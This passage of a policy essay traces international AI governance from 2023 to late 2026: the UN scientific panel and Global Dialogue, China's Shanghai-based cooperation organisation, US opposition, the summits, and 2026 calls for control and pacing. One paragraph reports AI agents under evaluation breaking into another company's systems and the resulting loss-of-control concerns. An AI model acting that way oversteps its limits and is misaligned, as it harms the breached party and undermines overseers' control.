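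The report is good evidence that Britain was not the main obstacle in 2023, because ten months after Bletchley a UN body that had been asked to consider an international agency also found too little support for one. The UN body did not name the reluctant governments.

### A panel of scientists and a yearly dialogue

In September 2024, member states accepted in principle an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they spent most of the next year negotiating the details. The General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in a session summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Both deal only with non-military AI.

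The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and publish annual reports on the evidence. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, they came from more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them. The panel therefore has a parent organisation, which Bengio's report lacks. But governments do not approve the panel's text line by line, so they can disown its findings more easily than the IPCC's.

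When the appointments came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and opposed them, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press reported in The Republic that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The panel includes two experts from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States could not stop the panel because the General Assembly decides by majority and because the panel, unlike an inspectorate, can work without American secrets or access to American companies' models.

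The panel has also been much faster than the IPCC. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security and human rights. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They reported that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but may lose the chance to act if they wait for it to be conclusive.

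In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions that researchers had long warned about had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it saw no assurance that humans could reliably control more capable agents. That concern is close to the first of the advisory body's reasons for founding an agency.

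The panel commented within months by covering one incident and releasing an unedited version, but it had no power to make OpenAI change anything. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority if they do not balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The American vote shows how hard that balance will be to achieve, since the government with the most influence over frontier companies rejects the panel altogether.

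The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society attended the two-day meeting, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, but governments settled for one. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. The dialogue was therefore more representative than Bletchley, where 28 countries signed the declaration, but it is a forum for exchanging views and cannot adopt binding rules or test models.

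### China's organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (Pandaily, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, 2025). He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", and the plan included training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). With WAICO, China was offering an alternative to the exclusive clubs it had complained about to the Security Council in 2023.

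On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it has its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

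China's legislature ratified the agreement in November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited in the blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The spokesman said that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organisation physically running. His remarks suggest that most other members had not yet ratified and that WAICO had few staff, if any.

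WAICO is nevertheless the closest thing so far to an international AI body, with member states and its own mandate. Governments signed its founding agreement one year after China proposed the organization, compared with almost three years for the IAEA. This is further evidence that a shortage of time did not decide the outcome at Bletchley.

WAICO could move quickly partly because it requires little of its members. Before the signing, Chinese state media expected it to be a platform for cooperation on innovation (CGTN, 2026), and the Foreign Ministry now emphasises help for developing countries. Neither description includes the power to test a model, inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a more powerful system, so China has founded an international body without putting its own AI companies under international control.

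The membership also reflects the division at Bletchley. Britain kept China out of its testing group, and none of the WAICO founders that these reports name belongs to the G7. WAICO is open to every country, however. Chinese companies release some of the strongest models that anyone can download, so China can promise poorer members useful technology in a way that Britain could not in 2023.

### The American position since 2025

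The Biden administration proposed no international AI body in 2023, but it was willing to work through international forums. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped to shape the G7 code. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The Trump administration objects to international governance of AI in principle, and its officials have become blunter about it over time:

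- **February 2025.** Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He still wanted "international regulatory regimes", provided that they fostered AI instead of strangling it.
- **July 2025.** The White House complained in *America's AI Action Plan* that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It wanted American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in these bodies.
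- **September 2025.** Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".
- **September 2026.** The United States again rejected international controls at a Security Council meeting, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

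The two administrations may have differed less than these statements suggest on an inspectorate with power over American companies. Biden's officials never publicly rejected one, but nobody is known to have asked them to accept one, and they described their own policies as the model for other countries. The administrations differed more clearly on weaker bodies. Biden's government supported Bengio's report and started the network of institutes, while Trump's voted against a panel that can only publish. The United States would probably have accepted a modest scientific body in late 2023, but by 2026 it would not have accepted even that.

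The Trump administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. Talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower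 promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear what the guardrails contain, and the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Still, the talks suggest that the United States and China can reach some agreements on AI safety despite their rivalry. An incident channel works even if each side reveals only what it chooses. It needs no foreign inspectors and gives no vote to third countries, so it avoids most of what both governments would dislike about an international agency.

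### Paris and Delhi

The Bletchley process could in theory have itself become an institution, since governments had agreed to keep meeting. France hosted the next summit after Seoul, in February 2025, with India as co-chair. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, culture, innovation and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

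Britain, which had started the summits, did not sign, and neither did the United States. Vance's speech suggests that the Americans feared too much regulation. A British government spokesperson gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. Some observers suspected that Britain was following Washington, but the British government denied this.

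India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and access to AI. This time more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration, whose commitments were voluntary. The United States still opposed an international body, and Kratsios told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

The summits did not grow into an institution, largely because each host could start again, choosing the name, subjects and guests and paying for its own meeting. A host gains prestige from a new declaration or fund, but very little from checking whether countries kept the promises they had made to the previous host, and no permanent secretariat exists to do so. A charter for a new organisation would take longer to negotiate than one host's turn allows, and a host that wants as many signatures as possible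 has good reason to leave it out.

Even the list of participants changes between summits, and an organisation needs to know who its members are before it can collect dues from them. The UN advisory body pointed out that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse.

The changing hosts are only part of the explanation, because the UN climate conference also moves from country to country. It has a treaty that fixes its members and purpose, and a permanent secretariat in Bonn that prepares the next meeting. The G7 has neither, but it lasts because it has the same few members every year. The AI summits had no treaty or fixed membership. The parts of the Bletchley process that kept working between summits, mainly the institutes and Bengio's report, were the ones that national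 governments paid for continuously.

### Governments ask again in 2026

In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's annual gathering, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general had just called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

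President Alexander Stubb of Finland, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and other leaders made the clearest request for an international body on 21 September, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They wanted companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

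Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the call at its launch, as did von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, as well as Kazakhstan, which had joined China's organisation. The call therefore reached well beyond the like-minded countries of 2023. But the launch signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, where nearly all frontier developers are based. The signatories could found an institution without those four countries, but it would have very little to verify.

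Two days later, AI executives addressed the Security Council. Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). These proposals would require governments to cooperate but not necessarily to create a new organisation. In 2023, Altman's company, OpenAI, had asked for an authority that could inspect AI projects and restrict deployment.

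France tried a joint commitment by governments and companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked a means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. President Emmanuel Macron suggested making the call's principles a condition for access to markets, which resembles the import bans that Trager and colleagues had proposed in 2023. If the EU adopted this condition, it would give the call some force.

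Guterres made what was probably his last major attempt on 23 November, five weeks before leaving office. At a summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted, he called on member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted them to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not say which organisation would provide the oversight. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a "kill switch" that a small state could use by itself to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, and thought it should be a condition of sale.

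### What people in the companies proposed

Three proposals from inside the AI industry attracted much attention in 2026, and none asked for an international body. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify an organisation that would decide when to use these tools.

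Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. In 2023, people had wanted an AI version of the IAEA to have these powers, but Amodei would give them to a national government.

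Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman preferred an agreement among the laboratories, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

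| Proposal in 2026 | Who would act | New international body? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | The US government, in an international effort | No |
| Stubb, Støre and others (September) | Companies, governments and UN members | Yes, to be explored |
| Paris Call (November) | Governments, researchers and companies together | No |
| Guterres in Bridgetown (November) | UN member states | Left open |
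| Amodei (November) | A national legislature | No |
| Altman and Brockman (November) | The laboratories | No |

A national law or an agreement among companies could take effect sooner than a treaty. But an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and a company could leave a voluntary agreement when a competitor pulled ahead. The laboratories also disagree about what to measure. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An international institution that had to act when models crossed a capability threshold would face the same problem, and governments would also have to agree on which measure to use.
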